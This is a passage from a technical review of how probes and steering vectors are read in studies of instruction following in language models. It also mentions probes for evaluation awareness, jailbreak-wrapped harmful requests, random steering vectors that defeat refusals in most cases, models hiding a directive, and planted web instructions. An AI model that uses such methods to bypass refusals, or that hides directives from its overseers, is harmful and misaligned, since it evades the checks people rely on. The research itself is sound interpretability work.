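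Response length can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often test a predictor at a fixed fraction of each run, such as a quarter of the way through, but nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published predictor and found an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark. The AUROC fell to 0.57 when they stopped every run after a fixed number of turns that gave the predictor about as much of the run. The final length alone gives an AUROC of 0.61.

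Rocchetti and Ferrara also plot accuracy against the fraction of the response completed. Halfway through a 20-word sentence is word ten, and halfway through a four-word sentence is word two, so at any given fraction a probe could work out the final length from the token's position. This may raise accuracy on their two counting tasks. The same problem could affect probes for progress through a chain of reasoning if researchers compare them at equal fractions.

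### When the label and the format coincide

A type-only probe is possible because the type of instruction partly predicts the label. Sometimes an irrelevant property predicts the label perfectly. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) train probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). The 250 questions for each kind of reasoning come from a separate benchmark, so the benchmark alone predicts the label. The best probe classifies every question correctly.

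They then fit a regression that predicts the activations from the question's benchmark, the number of answers it offers, and the length of the response. After they subtract these predictions from the activations, a new probe's accuracy is about 33.5%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the original probe was detecting the format of the questions rather than the kind of reasoning.

The subtraction doesn't establish this, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning coincide in these data. Removing everything that linearly identifies the benchmark also removes everything that linearly identifies the reasoning. Neither the perfect score nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence about whether the model represents the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues have better evidence from steering, where moving the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another had no significantly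 greater effect than moving them in random directions, though that test could still have missed a small effect.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes that seem to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Benchmark questions have a characteristic layout, and a probe may respond to that layout whether or not the model recognises the test.

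The instruction studies are easier to repair because a given type of instruction can lead to both successes and failures, so researchers can compare prompts within that type. They can't do this when each benchmark supplies only one label. The same caution applies to Rocchetti and Ferrara's check of whether their signals are specific to constraints, because they compare prompts in the chat template with open-ended text that has no template. A weaker signal in the open-ended text might reflect the missing template instead of the missing constraint.

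*Excess Separability* (2026) reviews the usual safeguards. One is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit meaningless labels. A probe that reads only the type of instruction would pass this check, because type predicts success but can't predict random labels. Another is to compare the probe with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the examples. For Heo and colleagues' prompts, such a classifier would be given the type and wording of the instruction but no activations.

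### Information that the model may not use

Even when a probe passes all these checks, there may be a gap between what it reads and what the model uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examine this gap in Gemma-2-9B. They instruct the model to answer factual statements incorrectly and apply an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They also use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a sum of simpler features, each with its own direction. It has 16,384 features at the layer they study.

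One ranking of the features uses alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The other uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features are in the top 16 of both rankings. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features most aligned with the probe aren't the ones to which the answer is most sensitive.

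The researchers then delete two equal-sized sets of features, one of features that rank highly on both lists and one of features that rank highly only for the probe, and count how many answers each deletion changes.

| Deleted from the activation | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 13–27%, depending on how many |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
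| The probe's whole direction | 18% |

Deleting the probe-only features shifts the probe's output about five times as much as deleting the shared ones, but changes fewer of the model's answers. A probe's output can therefore change a lot while the model's behavior changes little.

The model doesn't entirely ignore the probe-only features, which have about six times the effect of random ones, and the probe's direction as a whole clearly matters. Alignment also doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead choose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, deleting them changes 17.6% of answers. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a probe's weights don't show which features the model relies on. The evidence comes from one layer of one model choosing between two words.

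The experiment also shows how easily a researcher could mistake another effect for compliance. In one run, the model was told to lie but answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any deletion, so it wasn't following the instruction much. Deleting the 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The share of incorrect answers, which counted as compliance, rose from 60 to 67%. A researcher who measured only compliance would record an improvement and might conclude that the deletion had made the model more willing to lie. Tiwari and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the deleted features had been pushing the model towards "True".

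### What common labels record

Researchers tend to name a probe after the property they hope it reads, but the probe is trained only on labels, and even a careful label can support several readings. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, measure whether an answer is of a kind the instruction permits ("instructional accuracy") separately from whether it is correct. This helps to separate compliance from competence, but a model may give the permitted kind of answer by default. The table lists labels that studies of instructions and related behaviour often use.

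| Label | What it records | What else a probe could be reading |
|---|---|---|
| Complied or failed, pooled over types of instruction (Heo and colleagues) | Whether the model's response passed an automatic check | The type of instruction, its wording, the model's competence |
| Correct or incorrect supplied response (Rocchetti and Ferrara) | Whether a text from another source fits the prompt | How improbable the text is, or its style |
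| Successful or failed attempt, pooled over problems (Bulut; Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | How the attempt ended | Which problem it is, how hard it is, how long the attempt has run |
| Success rate on a prompt (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*) | How often the model gets the prompt right | The topic, or how hard people find the question |
| Permitted kind of answer (Bigoulaeva and colleagues) | Whether the answer is of a kind the instruction allows | How many kinds it allows, or the model's usual answer to that query |
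| Which instruction the prompt contains | The instruction's identity | A few key words, the topic, the length of the prompt |
| Refused or answered | How a classifier judged the response | Whether the request looks harmful |
| Share of the response completed | Position relative to the final length | The number of tokens so far and the usual length for such prompts |
| Kind of reasoning (Sahoo and colleagues) | The benchmark a question came from | Vocabulary, layout, number of answer options |
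| Test or ordinary use (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) | Which set of prompts an example came from | The layout of benchmark questions |

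## How steering studies mistake one reading for another

Steering can show that a vector changes what a model writes, whereas a probe may detect information that the model never uses. But when steering makes a model follow an instruction more often, the vector may have supplied content that the model was missing, or made the model more likely to act on content already in the prompt. It may also have moved the model to another stage of the task, so that it behaves, for example, as if its answer were nearly finished.

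Suppose a user asks for an answer in at most three sentences, and adding a steering vector raises the model's success rate from 60% to 80%. The vector might encode "at most three sentences", make the model more inclined to do whatever the user asks, or make it end its answers early.

The success rate doesn't distinguish these vectors because different changes can raise compliance propensity, p = qk + (1 − q)b, by the same amount. Suppose the model sets out to comply half the time (q = 0.5), succeeds in 90% of those attempts (k = 0.9), and otherwise satisfies the instruction by chance 30% of the time (b = 0.3). Then p is 0.60. Raising q to about 0.83 brings p to 0.80, and so does raising b to 0.7. A vector could raise b by shortening every answer, whether or not the prompt asks for a short one.

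### A prompt with the instruction minus a prompt without it

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues build their vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain request, such as for some facts about Lionel Messi. The other adds an instruction, such as to answer in valid JSON. The researchers subtract the activations at the last token of the two prompts and average over N requests:

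v = (1/N) Σ [h(request + instruction) − h(request)]

They then add a multiple of v at every token position in one layer. For format instructions, they choose the multiple so that the activation's component along v matches its average on prompts that contain the instruction.

Averaging removes whatever is specific to Messi but leaves all three readings possible. Only one prompt in each pair contains the instruction and puts the model in a position to comply with it, so v includes the content and may include a readiness to comply. In chat models, the last token is the template token that opens the reply, where the model is choosing its first word. For JSON, v can therefore include the first step of the task, writing an opening brace. The average also includes every pair, whether or not the model would go on to comply, so v captures the difference between having an instruction and not having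 one, rather than between obeying and disobeying.

Stolfo and colleagues test format instructions on four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt doesn't include the instruction, about 10% of responses satisfy it by accident, as when a short answer happens to have no commas. Steering raises this to about 30%. A vector that only made the model more likely to act on the prompt's content could not produce this gain, because the instruction isn't in the prompt. The result favours the content reading, where content means an operation the model can carry out, though a vector that only triggered certain tokens could explain some of the gain.

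When the prompt contains the instruction, the models follow it 60 to 90% of the time without steering, and steering notably improves two of the four. All three readings remain possible, because the vector could be repeating the instruction's content, strengthening the model's tendency to act on it, or pushing the model towards the first step of carrying it out.

For instructions about upper and lower case, steering alone works better than the written instruction alone in two of the models. The text should convey the content at least as completely as the vector does, so the advantage probably comes from adding the vector at every token, which maintains its influence as the response grows.

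Another method can only strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their weight by e^B before normalisation. On a Llama model, this raises success from 69 to 88% on instructions to express an emotion and from 86 to 93% on instructions about how the AI should present itself, but it doesn't improve results on factual questions or on avoiding toxic text. The gains must come from giving the written instruction more influence, which needn't involve a separate intent to comply.

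Steering vectors could work the same way, by directing the model's attention back to the instruction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this for refusal vectors in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) by freezing every attention score during steering. Performance fell by only 8.83%, so those vectors mostly don't work by redirecting attention.

### Instructions that need one thing at one moment

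Stolfo and colleagues steer only if doing so at some layer improves accuracy on a small validation set without ruining the text. Their list of chosen layers therefore also shows which instructions a vector can convey. The table shows how many of the four models had at least one layer where steering helped.

| Instruction | Instruction absent from prompt | Instruction present |
|---|---|---|
| Use only lowercase letters | 4 | 3 |
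| Use no commas | 4 | 3 |
| Highlight some passages | 4 | 3 |
| Put the response in quotation marks | 3 | 3 |
| Answer in JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Give a title in double angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Divide the answer into a set number of sections | 0 | 3 |
| End with a particular sentence | 0 | 3 |

The vectors work best for instructions that ask for the same thing throughout the response. They do worse when the instruction requires something specific at a particular point, although quotation marks are an exception.

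Steering fails most clearly on the instruction to end with a particular sentence. One prompt might require "Hope you agree with me" and another a different closing line. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that averaging over these prompts loses the sentence that each one requires. If each difference in activations is s + dᵢ, where s is common to all the prompts and dᵢ belongs to one closing sentence, the dᵢ largely cancel and the average is close to s. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds this kind of cancellation more generally. The differences for individual examples are about the same size across its datasets, but their average is much smaller where they point in different directions.

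What remains in s may be something like "finish with a set phrase", which would explain why the vector helps in three models when the prompt supplies the sentence and in none when it doesn't. For this instruction, the results favour the second reading, in which the vector makes the model more likely to act on content in the prompt. The evidence is thin, though. Each instruction has only eight validation prompts and the researchers try several layers, so some gains may be due to chance.

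Timing could also contribute to the failure. A closing sentence belongs at the end, but the method adds the same vector at every token. Steering a model to give a title sometimes makes it write "<" over and over, which we would expect if the vector encoded the first step of the task and was added again at each token.

Vectors for banning a word fail for a different reason. When Stolfo and colleagues score the vocabulary against the vector for "do not mention fish", the top tokens include "fish" and the beginning of "aquatic", so adding the vector would push the model towards the forbidden word. They get better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. The original vector evidently represents the topic of the ban more strongly than the ban itself, as Ramnauth and Scassellati found with probes.

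### Obeying whoever gave the order

If a single direction controlled compliance, adding it should make a model follow many different instructions more often. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) tries to isolate such a direction in T5, an older family of models. It averages over 100 prompts in which the instruction conflicts with the familiar ending of a proverb. The paper argues that because each prompt has a different instruction and target word, their content cancels and leaves what separates following an instruction from reciting from memory. But every prompt also requires the model to avoid a familiar phrase, so the average could encode "don't finish the proverb" rather than a general readiness to comply.

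Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looks for a direction that would make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system message when the user contradicts it. The model follows an instruction much more readily when the prompt attributes it to a majority of professionals. Zeng takes the average activation at the end of such prompts, subtracts the average for prompts where system and user conflict, and adds the difference to the model's activations on new conflicts. Zeng hoped this would make the model treat the system message as it treats the majority.

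Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. In one test, the system message asks for at least ten uses of the word "like" in an explanation of linear regression, and the user asks for fewer than two. With the vector at high strength, the model uses the word 20 times, as the system message requires. When the two instructions are swapped, it uses the word 339 times, which violates the system message.

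These examples don't establish even that. The two instructions contradict each other, so a vector that strengthened both equally would give neither an advantage. A vector that produces many uses of "like" in both arrangements may only increase repetition. The 339 uses come from a single ungrammatical phrase that the model repeats until it stops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues excluded this kind of broken output.

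In Zeng's other main test, the model must name the capital of China. The system message requires fewer than five words, and the user requires at least 30. The answers get shorter as the steering strength increases. In the sample outputs, they meet the user's requirement at low strengths and neither requirement at higher ones. One answer has 29 words, and the two at the highest strengths have nine each, the last being "I is a fascinating city known at the West." The vector also shortens the answers when the two instructions are swapped, so shorter answers alone don't show growing obedience to the system message.

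A random vector of the same length also shortens the answers in the first arrangement once Zeng scales it up enough. Zeng describes this as random steering increasing instruction following, and suggests that amplifying certain features may bias the model towards compliance. A simpler explanation is that any large disturbance changes the length and fluency of the text, and the change happens to satisfy some instructions.

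The comparison by Guardieiro and colleagues suggests this is most likely when success only requires breaking a behaviour, such as refusal. Random disturbance can do that, but it rarely supplies specific content. On tasks where success means getting the model past its refusals, a random vector succeeds in 82.5% of cases, compared with 66.2% for the best purpose-built vector and 0.6% with no intervention. On tasks that require the model to express a particular emotion, the random vector succeeds in 3.3% of cases, no better than no intervention.

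An increase in compliance is weak evidence for a compliance direction if random vectors of the same size produce a similar increase. Some studies report effects that random or unrelated vectors don't match. Heo and colleagues' direction raised compliance more than random ones did, and Esakkiraja and colleagues' unrelated vector changed no decisions about tools. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, finds that replacing one of the plane's two defining directions with a random one worsens control in most models.

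The vector that Balp-Straffon and colleagues built for the same Llama model also did better than Zeng's, since it worked for some pairs of instructions in both arrangements. They derived it from probes that separated obeying the system message from obeying the user, whereas Zeng's came from two kinds of prompt with different wording.

A vector can have a reliable effect and still be mislabeled. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) derives two vectors for hiding a directive. When these are applied in reverse, the closest vocabulary tokens include "System" and Chinese words for "strictly follow". The vectors seem to concern the system prompt and strict obedience to it, not the particular goal the model was hiding.

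### Changing the answer without a readable answer

Reading a vector through the vocabulary in this way can itself be misleading, because vectors that steer the model well sometimes give nonsense. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Each vector is the average activation after a set of worked examples minus the average without them.

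Nadaf expected to find cases where an answer was readable from the activations but steering failed. Nadaf tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. An answer counted as readable if it was among the top ten tokens at some layer in more than 10% of cases, and steering counted as working if its accuracy was above 10%.

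| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

In the more common mismatch among the 72 combinations of task and model, steering works but the lens doesn't find the answer, which is the reverse of what Nadaf expected. In the base Llama model, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gives the right answer 88% of the time, but the lens never finds the capital in more than 5.6% of cases. Some vectors with over 90% accuracy have meaningless fragments, such as "deo" and "aber", as their top tokens.

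The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the lens readings come from runs without steering, and the best reading for capitals is at the last layer, where the lens is just the model's own prediction of the next token. The low figure therefore means that the model wasn't about to name the capital until Nadaf added the vector. Second, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens measure counts it only as the next token. A response that began "the city of Paris" would therefore count as a steering success, even though the lens measure could miss the answer.

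Nadaf also trained small neural networks to read the answers from the activations, and trained control networks on shuffled labels. The networks trained on real labels recovered the answer in five of the ten mismatched cases. Three of the other five involve the colours of objects, where there are so few possible answers that the control networks do at least as well. In those three cases, the test couldn't have detected the answer even if the activations contained it.

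Nadaf's main conclusion, that the vectors encode a computation to perform rather than an answer, is still plausible. A vector averaged over many countries can't contain the capital of each, just as Stolfo and colleagues' average couldn't contain each closing sentence. But in Nadaf's case the prompt still names the country, so later layers can work out the capital. This supports reading content as an operation.

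But every prompt template also names the task with a phrase such as "What is the capital of", even when there are no examples. The vector might therefore be making the model act on a request it has already read, or making it answer at once in a word or two. Nadaf moves vectors between different wordings of the same task and finds that most still work, so those vectors don't depend on one wording. To show that the vector supplies the task, Nadaf would have to get it to work in a prompt that doesn't mention capitals.

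How a steering vector produces the answer also seems to differ between models. In the chat version of Mistral, steering raises the share of cases in which an object's colour is readable at intermediate layers from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changes the readings for the tasks where the lens had failed. A monitor that used the lens to check for steering might therefore work on Mistral but miss steering in Llama and Gemma.

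### The same method on 36 models

Most steering studies test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks such as antonyms and translation. It compares each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contains five worked examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which steering recovers at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

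| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best cases, because they use the best layer for each combination and, in the second row, also the best strength and number of attention heads. The best layer and number of heads vary widely between models, and one Mistral model needs 128 heads before the vector for capitals has any effect. Post-training tends to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

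If a steering vector fails to work, that is poor evidence that the model lacks a representation of the task, since a different layer or strength might have worked. Success is evidence about the model tested, but other models may organise the same information differently.

### What a library would have to store

The vectors in an instruction library need to represent the content of instructions in a form that the model acts on. Stolfo and colleagues' vector for lowercase letters does this fairly well.

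A vector that represented only the instruction's meaning might do very little by itself, like the concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues extracted. A vector that represented only readiness to comply would have the same limitation. If it ignored who gave an instruction, it could also be dangerous in an assistant that reads web pages, because it might strengthen an instruction that an attacker had planted. A vector that represented only a stage of the task could make the model open a JSON object but would contain nothing about how to fill or close it.

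Representing the content is still not enough for some instructions. A fixed vector for "end with this sentence" would have to specify the sentence, and the model would have to detect when it had reached the end. Stolfo and colleagues handle the first problem for keywords by computing a new vector for each word from 20 example requests, so the library is partly a set of procedures for producing vectors. To handle the second, either the model must track its own progress or a program must add the vector at the right moment.

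*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) stores vectors for AI agents that carry out multi-step household tasks. Vectors from the same type of task are similar, and so are vectors from different tasks that both involve picking something up. The vectors may therefore partly encode a step that several procedures share. A vector for picking up a cup would help when the agent reaches the cup but interfere once the agent is holding it.

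Users also tend to give several instructions at once. Earlier work had found that merging vectors into one mostly failed, so Stolfo and colleagues add two vectors at different layers, which improves adherence to both instructions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares several ways of combining vectors for traits and finds that, with all of them, the text expresses the traits less well and becomes less coherent as the number of traits grows.

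Mixed readings may partly explain the loss of coherence. If each vector consists of its own content mᵢ and a component g shared by all instructions, such as a readiness to comply, then adding three vectors gives m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + 3g. The sum contains each instruction's content once but the shared component three times. This repetition would follow from the way the vectors are made, but nobody has shown that it causes the loss of coherence.

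Changing the weights given to steering vectors, or to the parts of a single vector, can help. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) keeps a small set of reusable vectors for each domain and finds a new combination of weights for each task. Horiba and colleagues reweight the parts of a single vector, changing how much it favours the permitted answers as a group and how much it favours the correct one. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a vector computed from a written instruction, this raises accuracy at judging film reviews from 11% to 80% on new examples. The comparison favours reweighting, because the researchers chose the layer that was best after reweighting. Reweighting along random directions can also improve accuracy, though by clearly less for vectors that come from instructions. Even so, the original vector evidently contained much of what the model needed, and a developer who judged it by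 its success rate would have missed this and discarded it.

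## Experiments that tell the three apart

A probe's accuracy or a steering vector's success rate can fit all three readings. The readings differ in which changes should affect a signal, meaning a probe's output or an activation's component along some direction. The table gives the predictions for a model that is listing ten fish and has been told not to include salmon. Compliance has two columns because a forecast of compliance and an intent to comply respond differently to some of the changes.

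| Change | Content | Forecast of compliance | Intent to comply | Execution state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban trout instead of salmon | Changes | Same, if both bans are equally hard to keep | Same | Same, if the list so far has neither fish |
| Compare runs of one prompt that will keep or break the ban | Same | Differs | Differs, unless the failures are bad luck or lack of competence | Same until the ban is broken |
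| Move from line three to line six | Same | Rises slightly, as fewer chances to fail remain | Same | Changes with each new fish |
| Supply a list with "salmon" on line four | Same | Drops to almost zero | Persists | Records the breach |
| Switch to another type of instruction | Changes | The same probe still works | The same probe still works | The same probe works if the task has similar steps |

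Five designs test these predictions. Researchers have run some of them, at least in part, and the rest are proposals that follow from the definitions of content, compliance and execution state.

### Cross instruction, outcome and stage

In ordinary data, the instruction, the outcome and the stage vary together. A researcher can separate them by collecting lists in eight cells, which combine two bans (salmon or trout), two outcomes (kept or later broken) and two stages (line three or line six). The researcher trains one probe for each property on equal numbers of lists from every cell, then scores it only on comparisons that hold the other two properties fixed. For example, the compliance probe has to rank lists that keep the salmon ban above lists that will break it, all at line six.

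The control is a classifier that gets the prompt text and line number but no activations. If a compliance probe does well on the pooled data but falls to chance (0.5) within cells, where the instruction and stage are fixed, it was detecting the instruction or the stage.

Researchers have run parts of this design, but the full three-way version is still a proposal. Zhao and colleagues crossed harmfulness with refusal, and Bulut scored probes within single problems.

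The scores for individual cells matter as well as their average. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes trained on 900 dishes predict which ingredients a model will leave out of 100 other dishes. The probes do no better than the 77.4% baseline at layer 8. They beat it modestly in the middle layers, where most of the gain comes from a minority of the constraints. The model may therefore have a clear signal for a few constraints and none for the rest, but an average over all of them would suggest a weak general signal. Asking the model directly is more accurate than any of the probes, so its own answer would be a useful second baseline.

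### Sample one prompt many times

Prompts within a cell can still differ in wording and difficulty, and using a single prompt removes those differences. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, put one harmful request inside a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals) and sampled 100 responses from each of three models at temperature 0.8. They chose models that both complied and refused reasonably often. Another language model labelled each response, and the researchers fed each response back through the model that produced it to record activations at tokens 1, 3, 5 and 10.

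At the end of the prompt, all 100 runs have the same activation, so any probe has to start at 0.5. The aim is to find the token at which the outcome becomes predictable.

A rise in probe accuracy could mean that the model has settled on an outcome, or only that the text generated so far reveals it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids generated tokens because their activations mix the model's knowledge with information from the text it has already generated. An experiment with only one prompt has to probe those tokens, so its control is a classifier that reads the same tokens as text. If the classifier predicts the outcome as early and as well as the probe does, the probe adds no evidence of a hidden decision.

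Cutting each response at the chosen token and regenerating the rest measures commitment more directly. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does this with written reasoning and finds that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones. Lists that keep a ban could likewise repeat their outcome more often than lists that break it, so the two groups need separate rates. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) works token by token, using statistical models to find abrupt changes in the distribution of outcomes and "forking tokens", where a different token would have led to substantially different outcomes.

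A small sample of continuations can make a model look more committed than it is. Ri and colleagues use a measure of variation that equals 1 when the continuations split evenly, but if each of n continuations is a coin flip, the measure averages only 1 − 1/n. They sample eight continuations, so they compare their results with 0.875 instead of 1.

Early commitment would be the wrong explanation if continuations kept splitting in much the same way until the decisive word. For example, if "salmon" has a 2% chance of appearing on each of ten lines, the chance of finishing without it rises gradually from 82% at the start to 98% after nine lines without it, even though no line decides the outcome unless "salmon" appears on it.

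Models break some instructions much earlier than this. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), models told to avoid a letter of the alphabet use it almost immediately or not at all. For an instruction like that, the researcher needs readings at each of the first few tokens.

Researchers have used repeated sampling to study refusals and reasoning. Applying it to an ordinary instruction, such as the ban on salmon, is still a proposal.

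### Compare the model's own responses with supplied ones

An execution probe trained on the model's own lists should also work on supplied lists, because execution state doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A forecast that the model forms before it starts writing should predict only the model's own list.

*LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, treats a probe for response length at the first generated token as a test of planning, and one at the last token as a test of awareness. Repeating the test with supplied responses of random lengths would help interpret these probes. The last-token probe should still work, because the whole response is available by then. The first-token probe should fail, whether it had been detecting a plan or just the length the user requested. The comparison therefore separates execution state from anything present at the start, but separating a plan from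 the request requires sampling several responses to the same prompt.

The design can't isolate authorship, because a supplied list that happens to match one the model wrote produces identical activations. The supplied and model-written sets differ in how likely the model was to write each text, so a probe might be detecting this likelihood. The researcher should match the sets on the probabilities the model gives to their tokens, and test a classifier that uses only those probabilities. If an execution probe stops working after the matching, it was probably detecting likelihood.

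The same design can test for intent, which should persist after a supplied "salmon" on line four. But supplied text can also change the model's behavior. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured whether models followed a user's instruction or the pattern set by supplied assistant turns that went against it. Across 13 models, the rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. A model may likewise treat its own apparent breach of the ban as a pattern to continue, and a fall in the signal would then reflect a real loss of intent. This is less likely with one supplied breach than with several.

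Rocchetti and Ferrara used only responses supplied to the model, while Merzouk and colleagues used only responses the model generated. A proposed experiment would train on one kind of response and test on the other.

### Insert or delete a completed step

Suppose an unnumbered list has six lines so far: cod, tuna, herring, eel, pike, carp. Deleting "herring" should move an execution signal back one step. If the signal tracks the number of different fish, replacing "herring" with a second "cod" should also move it back one step, even though the list still has six lines. Adding "perch" should move the signal forward.

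The control edit adds text without completing a step, such as "(found in cold rivers)" after "pike". If a signal changes as much for this comment as for the perch, it is tracking position. A signal that does not change for the second "cod" is tracking lines.

Even if the signal passes and the model finishes with exactly ten different fish, the model may not have used the signal, because it could have recounted from the edited text. To check, the researcher should also keep the edited text and restore the old activation. If the model relies on that activation, the finished list will be off by one fish.

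Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they disrupted a character count by inserting "@@", and Shan and colleagues moved a model past a record by copying activations. The version with matched comments and repeated fish is a proposal.

### Hold out whole types of instruction

A general compliance signal should work on types of instruction that weren't in the probe's training data. The scores of Heo and colleagues' probes fell to about 0.5 on a new type, but some of Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes transferred. In Llama, their probe for whether a text is on the requested topic had an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.87 on instructions about sentiment and instructions to leave out a word.

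A score of 0.5 on the new type is evidence against a general signal only if another probe could score higher on that type. If the model is equally likely to comply with every prompt of that type, no probe that reads only the prompt can score above 0.5. The control is therefore to train and test a second probe on the new type. If the second probe scores above 0.5 and the transferred probe does not, the original signal was specific to the types the transferred probe was trained on.

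Narrow training data can also make a probe fail. Merzouk and colleagues tested probes that predict remaining length on prompt sets absent from the training data. Probes trained on maths, trivia and other natural-language prompts beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. A probe trained on two types of instruction might therefore fail on a third even if all three share a signal.

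Including opposites among the new types helps, such as "never mention salmon" and "mention salmon". If a probe detects whether "salmon" is about to appear, a positive reading predicts failure for the first instruction and success for the second. If that probe was trained on bans, its AUROC on requests to include a word will be well below 0.5, and averaging the AUROCs for the two types would hide this.

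### Control tasks

Some of the accuracy of a probe that passes these tests might still come from fitting quirks of its training data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

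What a control can rule out depends on what it randomises. When Merzouk and colleagues shuffle the remaining lengths within each response, their probe's average error rises from 34.5 tokens to 67.6, close to the 70.2 of a constant guess. The real probe is therefore not just fitting noise. But shuffling within a response also breaks the link between length and position, so the control doesn't show whether the real probe uses any information beyond position.

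*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's reasoning will recover the right answer. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers outperform their controls, with average AUROC gaps of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. Position alone can't explain these gaps because the shuffling preserves each position's success rate.

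For a property that changes step by step, *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between examples. Nearly every ordinary fish list has three different fish at line three and six at line six, so swapping would barely change the labels, and selectivity would be close to zero however accurate the probe was. Only lists with repeats, comments or missing lines can show that a probe is reading the number of different fish rather than the line number.

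*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the model being probed has random weights. That accuracy must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

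A highly selective probe for an instruction has found something real in the activations, but it could be the instruction's content, an intent to comply, or the execution state.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model behaves differently once a property is removed from its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe works. It then measures the model's performance on a task. The method applies only where the first probe succeeds.

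Applied to the fish list, the three readings predict different damage:

- Erasing which fish the user banned should let salmon in, but the list should still have ten lines.
- Erasing an intent to comply should make the model break many kinds of instruction that it can still repeat correctly.
- Erasing execution state should make the model stop too early or too late, without making it more likely to mention salmon on any given line.

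As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions. Removing directions that only predict compliance should do no more harm than removing random ones.

Rocchetti and Ferrara did only the erasing half of this procedure, stopping when a probe's accuracy fell below 55%. To complete the test, the model would have to generate its responses from the altered activations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) show that the usual erasing procedure also makes random changes to the activations, and they recommend two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of two groups, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents a linear probe from recovering the property. With either method, the researcher should still check that probes for the other two readings work as well as before.

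If removing a direction from a model's activations leaves its behaviour unchanged, the result is hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A model may encode the same property in several directions, so its behaviour can survive the loss of one. Training a fresh probe after the removal shows whether the property can still be decoded. The property may also survive at other tokens. Erasing "salmon" from the activations at line six has little effect if the model can still attend to the prompt.

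### The swap test

An interchange intervention is activation patching tied to a specific hypothesis about how the model works. The researcher writes down an algorithm the model might be using, such as "store the number requested, count the fish, and stop when they match", and works out how its output would change if one quantity were different. The researcher then copies the corresponding activation from another run and checks whether the model's output changes in the same way.

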